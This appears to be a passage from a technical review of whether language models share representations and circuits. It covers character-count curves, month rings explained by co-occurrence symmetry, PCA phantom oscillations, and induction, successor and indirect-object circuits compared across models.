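The fitted period is also close to 155 in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The periods may match because both studies fitted the curve on text wrapped to 150 characters. Repeating the fit on text wrapped to 100 characters would show whether the period depends on the line width.

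T-Tech found another similarity to Haiku in existing feature dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Many features are most active at a particular character count, such as 62 for one Llama feature and 69 for one Gemma feature. Their peaks cover almost the full range from 0 to 149.

### The comparison step in a larger Llama

The best evidence for boundary heads outside Claude comes from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Dunefsky and colleagues asked it for sentences of a given length, such as ten words ending in "telescope". Three heads in layer 18 read the target length. One responds most strongly early in the sentence, one in the middle and one just before the end, so, like Haiku's boundary heads, they cover different distances.

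The researchers then gave the model several random strings of equal length, from which it could infer where the next string should end. The token that closes each string holds the string's length. When the researchers replaced the activations at these tokens with ones from shorter strings, the model ended the next string early, at roughly the shorter length.

In the three heads, the keys for target length and the queries for current position lie on similar curves, with ringing like that in Haiku. In two of the heads, each position best matches the target length equal to it, while in the third, earlier positions match longer targets. Haiku also has one boundary head that keeps its curves aligned and others that shift them.

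Dunefsky and colleagues call this the same motif. Their case rests on the resemblance between plots, however, and two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study. The tasks differ too, since they traced the heads on sentences and strings, not on wrapped prose. The table shows which parts of the Haiku account these studies checked in each Llama model:

| Finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
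|---|---|---|
| Heads build the count from token lengths | No test | No test |
| The count lies on a low-dimensional curve | Yes | Yes, for position in a string |
| Sparse features cover the curve | Yes | No test |
| Removing the curve harms line breaks | Yes | No test |
| Heads align the count with the target length | No test | Yes, for strings |
| Several heads cover different distances | No test | Yes, for sentences |
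| Perpendicular codes for space and word length | No test | No test |
| Strings such as @@ disrupt the count | No test | No test |

The evidence for Llama-3.1-8B covers the character count but not how the model uses it. Results from the 70-billion-parameter model provide part of the missing comparison, but finding one step in each model doesn't show that either model carries out the whole sequence.

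### Similar pictures, different codes

GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token according to its position in the text, and researchers had already seen that these vectors form a helix. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, plotted them for every position except the first, which is an outlier. After a suitable rotation, three of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions hold about 90% of the variance in these vectors. The helix was clear in eight of the nine GPT-2 models compared, all except GPT-2 XL.

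Yedidia could not explain why GPT-2's position information forms a helix. A reader suggested that the shape lets a head look back a fixed number of tokens by applying the same rotation at every position, much as a boundary head can use the same twist for every line width. But the helix represents token position from the start of the text, while line breaking requires a count of characters since the last break. GPT-2 small has a clear position helix, yet its character count is the least readable in T-Tech's comparison.

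The helix for whole numbers is different again. Llama-3.1-8B has both a number helix with base-10 periods and a character-count curve that makes about one turn over 155 characters. The angles between nearby values show the difference:

| Values | Character-count curve | Number helix, period 10 | Number helix, period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 and 28 | 2° | 36° | 180° |
| 27 and 37 | 23° | 0° | 0° |

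The count curve keeps neighbouring values close together, which suits estimating how much space is left on a line. The number helix suits exact arithmetic because it separates neighbours and groups numbers by their last digit. The typical errors fit this difference, since GPT-J's wrong sums are often off by exactly 10, while most of Llama's misplaced line breaks fall close to the correct width.

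## Why language statistics produce rings and curves

The month ring requires much less computation than the character-count curve, for which a model has to add up token lengths. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found the ring in simple word vectors built only from counts of which words appear near each other in Wikipedia. They trace it to how often pairs of months occur together, which depends mainly on how far apart the months are in the year.

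### A table of word pairs

Let P_ij be the share of nearby word pairs that consist of words *i* and *j*, and let P_i be how common word *i* is overall. If two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i·P_j. The co-occurrence matrix records the departure from this:

M(i, j) = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i·P_j))

An entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they occur together three times as often as that. All entries lie between −2 and 2.

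Word-embedding methods such as word2vec assign each word a vector so that the vectors' dot products approximate these entries. The best vectors are built from the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the matrix, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Within a set of words such as the months, each principal component of the embeddings is an eigenvector of the centred matrix, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

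Translation symmetry means that an entry depends only on the distance between its two words, so March and April have the same entry as September and October. Real text fits this only approximately. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) tested the fit on a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia. They replaced each month pair's entry with the average for all pairs the same distance apart, and these averages explained the original entries with an R² of 0.87.

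### Why the components are waves

With translation symmetry on a cycle, each row of the matrix is the row above shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Suppose we multiply it by a wave that goes round the year a whole number of times, cos(wm) for month *m*. The months *d* places ahead and *d* places behind have the same entry, and their two terms combine:

cos(w(m+d)) + cos(w(m−d)) = 2cos(wd)·cos(wm)

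The right-hand side is the original wave times a constant. Adding up all the separations therefore returns the same wave, rescaled, which makes it an eigenvector. For *n* items and a wave with *k* cycles, the eigenvalue is

λ_k = Σ over d of c(d)·cos(2πkd/n)

where c(d) is the entry for items *d* places apart. A sine wave has the same eigenvalue, because it is the cosine wave with a different starting point. The cosine and sine together are the two coordinates of a circle.

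The four seasons make a small example. Let each season have similarity 1 to itself, 0.2 to its neighbours and −0.4 to the opposite season:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Spring | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Summer | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

Multiplying the winter row by each wave gives its eigenvalue, except for the sine wave, which is zero at winter and needs the spring row:

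| Wave | Values from winter to autumn | Calculation | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Cosine, once a year | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 + 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Sine, once a year | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 + 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Alternating | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 − 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.2 | 0.2 |

Centring removes the constant wave. The two largest remaining components share the repeated eigenvalue and place the seasons on a ring, with winter at (0.84, 0), spring at (0, 0.84), summer at (−0.84, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.84). The alternating wave is a weaker third component. It raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the ring into a saddle.

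The months form a similar saddle, which researchers call a Pringle after the crisp, but a two-dimensional plot hides the bend. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted colours, years and dates in three dimensions and found clearly distorted loops and curves in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They suggest that some earlier papers missed this distortion because they used two-dimensional plots.

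Symmetry guarantees that the components are waves, but a ring dominates only if similarity falls with distance round the cycle. If neighbouring seasons had similarity −0.4 and opposite seasons 0.2, the once-a-year waves would have an eigenvalue of 0.8 and the alternating wave 2.0, so the main component would group winter with summer.

### Years and other open-ended sequences

In Wikipedia, the entries for both months and years fall roughly exponentially with separation. Years don't wrap around, however, so the earliest and latest ones have neighbours on only one side and their matrix isn't circulant. Karkada and colleagues solved this case too. The components are still sines and cosines, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The *n*th wave has amplitude

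a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²))

where k_n is its frequency and σ sets how slowly similarity falls with separation. Slow waves are therefore the largest. The slowest one runs roughly from the earliest years to the latest, and the next one separates the middle of the period from both ends, so a plot of the two shows an open arch. The faster, smaller waves add ripples in further dimensions.

The same waves explain why linear probes can read dates. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each additional wave improves the approximation. When Karkada and colleagues trained probes on vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, the training error fell at about the predicted rate as the number of components increased. Probes may therefore be able to read dates because of the statistics of text, without the model having a special mechanism for time.

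### How well the theory fits

The predicted curves closely resemble those in the Wikipedia word vectors and in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Storan and colleagues measured the fit for the months of the year in their own word vectors. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels.

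Some of the mismatches have clear causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers at unusual length. In the word vectors, which don't change with context, "May" lies off the month ring because it is also a common verb. In Gemma, it stays off the ring at every layer if the prompt is just "May", but moves towards its proper place over successive layers if the prompt begins "The month of the year is".

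The theory covers only word vectors, but *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (Du, He and Su, 2026) proves a related result for next-token prediction. Suppose a prompt names the day a project starts and asks which day it will finish. If moving the starting day forward shifts all the answer probabilities forward by the same number of days, then the optimal output vectors for the seven days have dot products that depend only on the interval between days. The same is true of the optimal final-layer vectors. Mistral-7B's output vectors approximately follow this pattern.

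The proof lets the final-layer vectors take any values within a size limit, so it does not depend on the design of the layers below or describe what they compute. It also shows that when the possible answers are interchangeable, as colours might be in replies to "what is your favorite color?", the best output vectors are all at equal angles to each other rather than in a ring.

### Removing the month pairs

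The ring does not seem to come only from sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues simulated removing those sentences by setting the entry for every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. They then built 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a ring in the right order, with "May" left out when computing the components. The dot products between months also came close to the original entries.

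Because the vectors have only 1,000 dimensions, they keep the strongest patterns in the whole vocabulary rather than reproducing the altered matrix and its zeros, as they could with enough dimensions. Season is one of those patterns. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach".

Karkada and colleagues model the time of year as a latent variable *t*, a hidden quantity that affects many words at once:

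P(i | t) = P(i)·(1 + g(t − t_i))

Here t_i is the time of year when word *i* is most common, and *g* is a function that peaks at zero. Averaged over the year, the rate at which two words occur together then depends only on the time between their peaks, so the translation symmetry extends to every seasonal word. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of these words. Pairs of months account for only 144 entries in the co-occurrence matrix, so changing those entries barely affects the waves when the vocabulary is large.

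A smaller experiment supports this explanation. Karkada and colleagues built vectors from only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the month pairs set to zero, and recovered the order of the months. They did not recover it with the number words from "one" to "seventeen". They had picked the seasonal words by their relation to the month vectors, which made success more likely, but adding randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly.

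Filtering a training set is therefore a poor test of whether a shape comes from the data. If researchers removed every sentence that mentions two months and the ring still appeared, they might wrongly conclude that the model's own calculations produced it.

### Curves that PCA draws by itself

Statisticians knew about these curves long before language models. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) describes examples from archaeology, ecology and psychology, and analyses one from politics. It compares the voting records of 401 members of the 2005 US House of Representatives, using a method closely related to PCA. The members form two horseshoes, one for each party.

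Their model of the data nevertheless places the members along a straight line, from left to right. The line bends because the measure of dissimilarity, 1 − exp(−distance), levels off, so it separates near neighbours well but is about the same for all distant pairs. An exponential of the same form describes the entries for years in Wikipedia. The order along such a curve can be real even when the bend adds no information.

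Random data can produce similar curves. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) studies a point that takes independent random steps. It proves that, for a long walk in many dimensions, the projection onto the *k*th principal component is a cosine wave that accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. Plotting one component against another gives a Lissajous curve, the figure traced when one sine wave sets the horizontal position and another sets the vertical.

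The result requires many more dimensions than steps. Gemma's residual stream roughly meets this condition for the years 1700 to 2020, with 2,304 dimensions for 321 years. Smooth-looking curves would therefore appear even if each year's vector differed from the previous year's by a random step.

Shinn (2023) called such patterns "phantom oscillations" and showed that they also arise in signals that are merely smooth or shifted in time. In a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that very different datasets can have the same principal components. A component's shape is thus poor evidence of what produced it.

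*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on data about atomic nuclei, lists the typical signs of phantom oscillations: each principal component has its own frequency, and slower waves explain more variance. The theory of language statistics predicts the same signs for representations of calendar years. In both cases, PCA produces waves because similarity falls smoothly with separation. The theory also explains why similarity falls in text, but observing the curve isn't enough to confirm that explanation.

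The month ring and the number helix are harder to explain as artefacts of smoothness. A random walk produces an arch with its ends far apart, whereas the month ring closes, so December and January must be similar. In GPT-J's number helix, smoothness would not single out periods of 2, 5 and 10, or put consecutive numbers such as 27 and 28 on opposite sides of a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark did find that the helix's circles tend to be larger when their periods are longer, as they would be in a phantom oscillation.

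Unlike PCA, persistent homology can detect a ring without first flattening the points onto a plane. *Context Is King* (2026) used prompts to impose a ring on a set of concepts in eight models, and confirmed the shape with this method. Models whose geometry matched the ring more closely were better at identifying adjacent concepts, with a rank correlation of 0.83, although model size may explain part of this. Since a prompt can rearrange the geometry, fixed statistics of the training text can't fully determine it.

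### Why the shapes recur

Separate models could develop the same shape because they learn from similar text, because they have similar designs and optimizers, or because the shape helps with a calculation they all need. These causes predict different results when researchers change the training text or the model:

| Cause | Same design, different text | Different designs, same text |
|---|---|---|
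| Text statistics | Shapes change with the statistics | Shapes agree |
| Architecture and optimizer | Shapes stay the same | Shapes differ |
| Usefulness for computation | Shapes appear wherever the text requires the calculation | Shapes agree if the designs solve the task in the same way |

The evidence favours text statistics as the source of the ring of months. Word vectors have the ring without any layers or attention heads, and GPT-2 has it but can't answer questions about months. Llama-3.1-8B can answer them, but it does so mainly by adding ordinary numbers.

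Storan and colleagues extended the theory to more symmetries, including rotations of a sphere, and applied it to stars and constellations. Mistral Large 2's representations of these objects form a pattern that reflects their positions in the sky. Word counts from four stargazing guides, with only 131,000 tokens in total, gave a rougher version of this pattern. Its average cosine similarity to the true positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Word counts from the Wikipedia sample, which is 130 times larger, were unrelated to position in the sky.

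However, the researchers picked the four guides from 24 astronomy books because their word counts correlated with the true positions, so the selection guaranteed some agreement. Their music example avoids this problem. Chord counts from 371 Bach chorales produced the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of keys in music theory, and a small transformer trained on chord sequences had the same arrangement.

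Architecture and optimizer seem to matter more for finer properties. In Fu and colleagues' controlled training runs, every architecture had the periodic peaks in its number embeddings, but the architecture and optimizer affected how well a probe could read remainders.

Where word pairs carry no information, usefulness to the network better explains these shapes. In modular addition, every number appears about equally often with every other number and with every answer, so a co-occurrence matrix would be nearly uniform, yet the networks still learn circles. Usefulness also better explains the curve for the character count, which isn't a word and so has no word co-occurrences.

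Even so, we can't tell from the waves whether the text or the task produced them. Gurnee and colleagues explain the ripples in the character-count curve with a toy model in which each point on a circle should be similar to its neighbours and unrelated to distant points. The best approximation of these similarities in five dimensions has ripples. The desired similarities form a circulant matrix, just as the month entries do, so the solution consists of the same waves.

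Text statistics and usefulness also overlap, because the ring helps with predicting nearby words, which is itself a task. A corpus drawn equally from the northern and southern hemispheres could help distinguish the effect of seasonal words on the month ring from the effect of its usefulness for calendar arithmetic. "Ski" would occur near "January" in half the texts and near "July" in the other half, so seasonal words would make the representations of those two months more similar. If the ring depends on seasonal words, it should weaken, unless months mentioned together and fixed dates such as Christmas are enough to maintain it. Calendar arithmetic is the same in both hemispheres, so a ring maintained by its usefulness for that arithmetic should not change.

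A shape that comes from the statistics of the text can still affect a model's answers. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), moving activations along curves for concepts such as colour and temperature changed the outputs smoothly. But any two models trained on ordinary web text are likely to represent the months as a ring, so finding the ring in both is weak evidence that they share an algorithm.

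A fairer comparison would first subtract what word vectors trained on the same text already share, much as Murphy and Brostow removed what co-occurrence statistics and GloVe could predict. Researchers could also check whether several models make the same corrections. Gemma, for example, moves "May" towards its place on the ring once the sentence makes clear that it is a month.

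## Attention heads and circuits that reappear across models

Word counts can explain why two models both arrange the months in a ring. If separately trained models also develop attention heads that do the same job, they share something that a table of word counts can't show, which is how they process text. Researchers began to report such heads in 2022, and the early results mostly supported universality. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) noted that the evidence was already mixed. Several types of head recur across language models, but small networks had seemed to split between the Clock and Pizza algorithms. The comparisons from 2026 are also mixed, and their results depend heavily on how researchers find the circuits and what they compare them with.

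### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. After "the red fox saw a red", it raises the logit of "fox", because "fox" followed "red" the first time. In a transformer, this takes two heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, copies each token's identity to the position after it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
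| Token | the | red | fox | saw | a | red |
| Copied from the position before | – | the | red | fox | saw | a |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 6, its query matches any position whose copied label is "red". Only position 3 has that label, so the head attends there, reads the token "fox" and raises that token's logit. The procedure works equally well on random tokens because it doesn't use their meaning.

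Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads emerge after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens of training in models of every size they studied. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found the same in the Pythia family, where most models developed these heads soon after 2 billion tokens. The Pythia models share their training data and batch size, which may be why they develop the heads at such similar points in training.

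The claim that induction heads recur across models rests mainly on a functional test. Researchers give a model text with repeated passages and score each head by how strongly it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. High scores in different models are evidence that a type of head recurs, but the high-scoring heads can be in different layers and behave differently on other text.

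Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, looked for the same circuit in Mamba, which has no attention heads and instead carries a state from token to token. Using sparse autoencoders, they found that most features are similar in Mamba and transformers. The induction circuits were also structurally analogous, with one difference. Mamba writes information about a token into its state at the next position, which they call the Off-by-One motif. In the example, "red" would enter the state as the model reads "fox". The two designs can therefore share much of an algorithm for copying even though Mamba has no heads that could correspond to a transformer's.

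### Successor heads

A successor head moves one step along a sequence, for example from "Monday" to "Tuesday". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, identified these heads from the model's weights. For a token *t*, they computed

logits = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E · t)

Here W_E turns the token into a vector, MLP₀ is the first MLP, W_OV turns what a head reads into what it writes, and W_U converts the result into logits. The calculation assumes that the head attends only to *t*. The head succeeds on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. A head counts as a successor head if it succeeds on more than half the tokens in eight sequences, which include numerals up to 200, number words, days, months and letters.

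Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, one head scored eight times as high as the next best. GPT-2 Large has no head that meets the definition, although GPT-2 models usually develop them.

To find which inputs the head in Pythia-1.4B uses, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the first MLP. For each number, they identified the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. Numbers with the same last digit tended to share this feature. For example, the feature for 2 is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "February", "second" and "twelve". A probe trained only on numerals to predict the remainder modulo 10 was correct for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as number words, months and Roman numerals.

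They then edited these features. As expected, subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 made the head treat the word as "seventh" and promote "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. The edits mostly failed when the new digit was smaller, because the head is biased towards larger numbers regardless of the feature. In two-thirds of those failures among the numbers 20 to 29, the result was ten too high.

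The features could not steer days or letters. Three of the probe's eight errors involved weekdays, which are also a difficult case for Llama's shared addition neurons. The head must therefore use information besides the remainder.

Gould and colleagues conclude that successor heads, which turn each item in a sequence into the next one, use similar features in every model. The examples they plot come from two Pythia models and a version of GPT-2 Medium, so the evidence for Llama-2 is mainly about the head rather than its features. Similar features are also less surprising than similar heads, because the number embeddings of many models already group numbers by last digit. The heads are therefore better evidence of a shared mechanism.

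On 64 prompts of ordinary text that contained numbered lists, removing the successor head's direct contribution lowered the correct answer's logit more than removing any other head's did. The same head also helps to complete acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager". The name "successor head" therefore describes only one of its functions, and a head with the same name in another model may have different additional functions.

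### The indirect-object circuit in other models

Induction heads also form part of a larger circuit, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced in GPT-2 Small in 2022. The task is indirect-object identification (IOI): after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". The circuit has three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
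2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this signal to turn later heads' attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

Tigges and colleagues followed this circuit through training in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one group of components passes to another. For each step in the circuit, they divided the effect of disrupting the expected heads by the effect of disrupting every head that could have contributed. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer, and it stayed stable once the circuit had formed.

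Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160m, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head lost its role late in training, just as another head took it over. Performance held up through such changes, so a model can keep an algorithm while replacing the components that carry it out.

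The circuits differed slightly between model sizes. Pythia-160m does the task without duplicate-token heads, while the larger models use them, and circuits tended to contain more components in larger models. A bigger limitation is that all these models come from one family with the same architecture and training data, so the study is much better evidence about scale than about independent training.

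*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-2 Small, trained on English, with a Chinese model that has the same architecture and number of parameters. Both use duplicate-token, induction, S-inhibition and name-mover heads in the same order. Only the English model has negative name movers, which lower the logits of names. The Chinese model instead has copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a repeated word. The models had no training text in common, so overlapping data cannot explain the match, but their shared architecture might.

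These studies all started from the head types already known in GPT-2 Small. Searching for known types can confirm that a model has them, but it can easily miss a different mechanism that produces the same answer.

### One set of heads for several tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether the IOI circuit serves other tasks in the same model. They first reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 Medium, then gave the model questions about coloured objects. For example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter are on a table, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil.

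GPT-2 Medium handles both indirect object identification (IOI) and the colour task by detecting a repeated word, using it to choose among the options and copying the chosen one. In IOI, the mover heads' attention is directed away from the repeated name. In the colour task, "content gatherer" heads use the repeated object to direct the mover heads' attention toward the colour to copy. The top 2% of heads for each task comprised 32 heads in all, of which 25 (78%) were in both circuits.

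Merullo and colleagues measured the overlap between the two circuits and then tested it with an intervention. In the colour task, the inhibition heads were active but suppressed all the colours alike. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave as it does in indirect object identification (IOI), accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The later heads also changed as expected from the IOI circuit, which is much stronger evidence of a common mechanism than a count of shared heads.

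In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) found a sub-circuit in both GPT-2 Small and Llama-2-7B that detects members of a sequence and predicts the next one. The same sub-circuit handles increasing sequences of numerals, number words and months, and it also affects tasks involving Spanish number words and arithmetic word problems.

### Heads with the right pattern and little effect

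Many studies identify attention heads by where they attend. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested whether models depend on the heads this method selects. The study covered four tasks and three models, each with about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense transformers, while OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP units.

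Xu replaced each selected head's output with its average over the prompts. For IOI, the share of prompts on which the right name was the top prediction changed by these numbers of percentage points:

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B (90.4% before) | OLMo 1B (87.8%) | OLMoE 1B-7B (58.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
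| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Xu compares these changes with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers. By this measure, a different type of head matters most in each model: previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE. Pythia has heads that attend to the right name as name movers should, but removing them slightly improves its performance.

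Pythia's name movers do appear to contribute. When Xu removed them together with the S-inhibition heads, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model began to prefer the wrong name on average. Either group may compensate for the loss of the other. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads cut the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95 logits but didn't change the top prediction, so a study that recorded only top predictions would have missed their role.

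The result for Pythia seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found name movers at work throughout the family. But Tigges and colleagues counted a head only if disrupting it also reduced the correct name's advantage, whereas Xu selected heads by attention alone. Xu also removed heads from the whole computation, so later components could compensate for the loss.

Some of Xu's other findings should be read with caution. On a sequence-continuation task, removing the selected heads lowered OLMo's accuracy by 81 points, but removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 58 on average. Xu also reports that GPT-2 Small puts the right name first on only 13% of IOI prompts, while Zhang and colleagues report 97.5%. The two studies use very similar sentences, so some detail of the set-up probably has a large effect.

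### Why overlap needs a baseline

Automated searches can find circuits without a list of head types. Researchers often use the Jaccard index to compare the results. It is the number of parts that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. An index of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing what values the same search produces when the mechanism is the same and when it is different.

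Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, provide both comparisons. They ran two search methods, EAP-IG and RelP, on six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks included addition, Boolean logic, IOI and exam questions. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 prompts:

| Circuits compared | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
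|---|---|---|
| Same task, different search methods | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Different tasks, both found with EAP-IG | 0.56 | Near 0 for most pairs |

At the level of heads and MLP blocks, changing the search method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. If one team searched Llama with EAP-IG and another searched Qwen with RelP, the circuits they found could have little overlap even if the two models worked identically.

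Redundancy can also lower the overlap. Suppose a model's circuit has ten essential connections and ten further steps, each of which can use either of two interchangeable connections. A search that keeps one connection per step returns 20 connections. If it picks between the interchangeable ones at random, two searches will share the ten essential connections and, on average, five of the others. The index is then about 15/25, or 0.6, even though the task and model are the same.

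In their copying study, Bayat Makou and colleagues searched repeatedly on a single group of tokens and found different circuits that performed alike. To check that their method could detect a true difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules, one that copies from the prompt and one that ignores it and uses a memorised answer. In six models where removing components had confirmed that the rules relied on different parts, the search found circuits that differed in both structure and performance.

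The way researchers test a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. In the copying task, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

High overlap can come from shared MLP blocks alone. If every task in a model uses the same 14 MLP blocks plus three heads of its own, any two circuits have an index of 14/20, or 0.7, whatever their heads do. Llama-3.2-3B comes close to this example. Li and Subramani found that all six of its task circuits share 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One of those heads mostly attends to the start of the text, whatever the task.

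Li and Subramani therefore tested whether each circuit is specific to its task. When they used EAP-IG to find circuits of heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. For neuron circuits, the gap was 29.4 points, but these circuits were less consistent across prompts. A task's neuron circuit typically covered 3.9% of the neurons that mattered for a single prompt, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks. Whether two tasks appear to share a mechanism can thus depend on whether the circuits are made of neurons or of heads and MLP blocks.

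This weakens the case for reading shared components as a shared algorithm, but it affects the result of Merullo and colleagues less. They counted only attention heads, so general-purpose MLP blocks cannot account for their 78%, and they supported the result with an intervention. Zhang and colleagues also had a useful control in BLOOM, a multilingual model. How often each head was active in English IOI correlated at 0.72 with Chinese IOI and at 0.48 with an unrelated English task, and the difference is more informative than the 0.72 alone.

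Two tasks can also share components because they need the same kind of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads selected on a symbolic task also affected a natural-language version of it. The paper notes that because both tasks end in "yes" or "no", the result cannot show whether the tasks share a way of handling evidence or a way of handling the answer.

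### When circuits fail to transfer

A more direct check is to run one task's circuit on another task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this for variants of the same task, such as IOI with two or three people. They tested 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and counted a transfer as successful if the borrowed circuit did about as well as the variant's own:

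| Transfer | Pairs | Median overlap of connections |
|---|---|---|
| Works both ways | 43 | 0.54 |
| Works one way | 86 | 0.55 |
| Works neither way | 7 | 0.45 |

Pairs of circuits that are fully interchangeable have similar overlap to pairs that transfer in only one direction. Pairs that transfer in neither direction have lower overlap, but there are only seven of them.

In one task, circuits that differed more in structure also differed more in function, unlike the copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied. The models read a list of objects in boxes and had to say what a given box contained. In Qwen, circuits for neighbouring places in the list had an overlap of 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and eighth places had an overlap of 0.41. The circuit for the first place recovered 93% of the model's performance on questions about that place, but only 27% on questions about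 the eighth.

The two studies agree where their tasks are most alike. One of the tasks Rai and colleagues included was completing repeated sequences, which is what induction heads do. On this task, all nine pairs of variants across the three models transferred in both directions. This may be because one mechanism suits every variant of copying.

Rai and colleagues also show that a single circuit can contain two mechanisms. In Llama, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, on a scale where 0 is equivalent to having no circuit and 1 to the full model. The box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A search on an equal mixture of the two tasks returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. A comparison across models could therefore match two such circuits without revealing whether either mechanism is the same.

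### Retrained copies and different families

Comparisons between model families need another baseline for how closely two copies of one model match when only the random seed differs. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 copies of each of their smaller designs and five of each GPT-2 Small design. They matched each head to the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention pattern, measured by cosine similarity, and averaged the best scores over all the copies.

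In an eight-layer model, average head stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose towards the end. Deeper models had a larger dip in the middle. Within the later layers, less stable heads tended to matter more to the model. Failing to find a matching middle-layer head in another model family is therefore weak evidence that the family has a different design, since a retrained copy of the original model might lack one too.

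The residual stream was much more stable than the heads, which fits the pattern of shared geometry with varying components. Training with AdamW, which uses weight decay, produced more stable heads than training with Adam. The scores probably overstate the agreement, since each is the best of several candidates. Some similarity is also automatic, because the first token of a prompt can attend only to itself in every head. This may partly explain why scores fell as prompts got longer.

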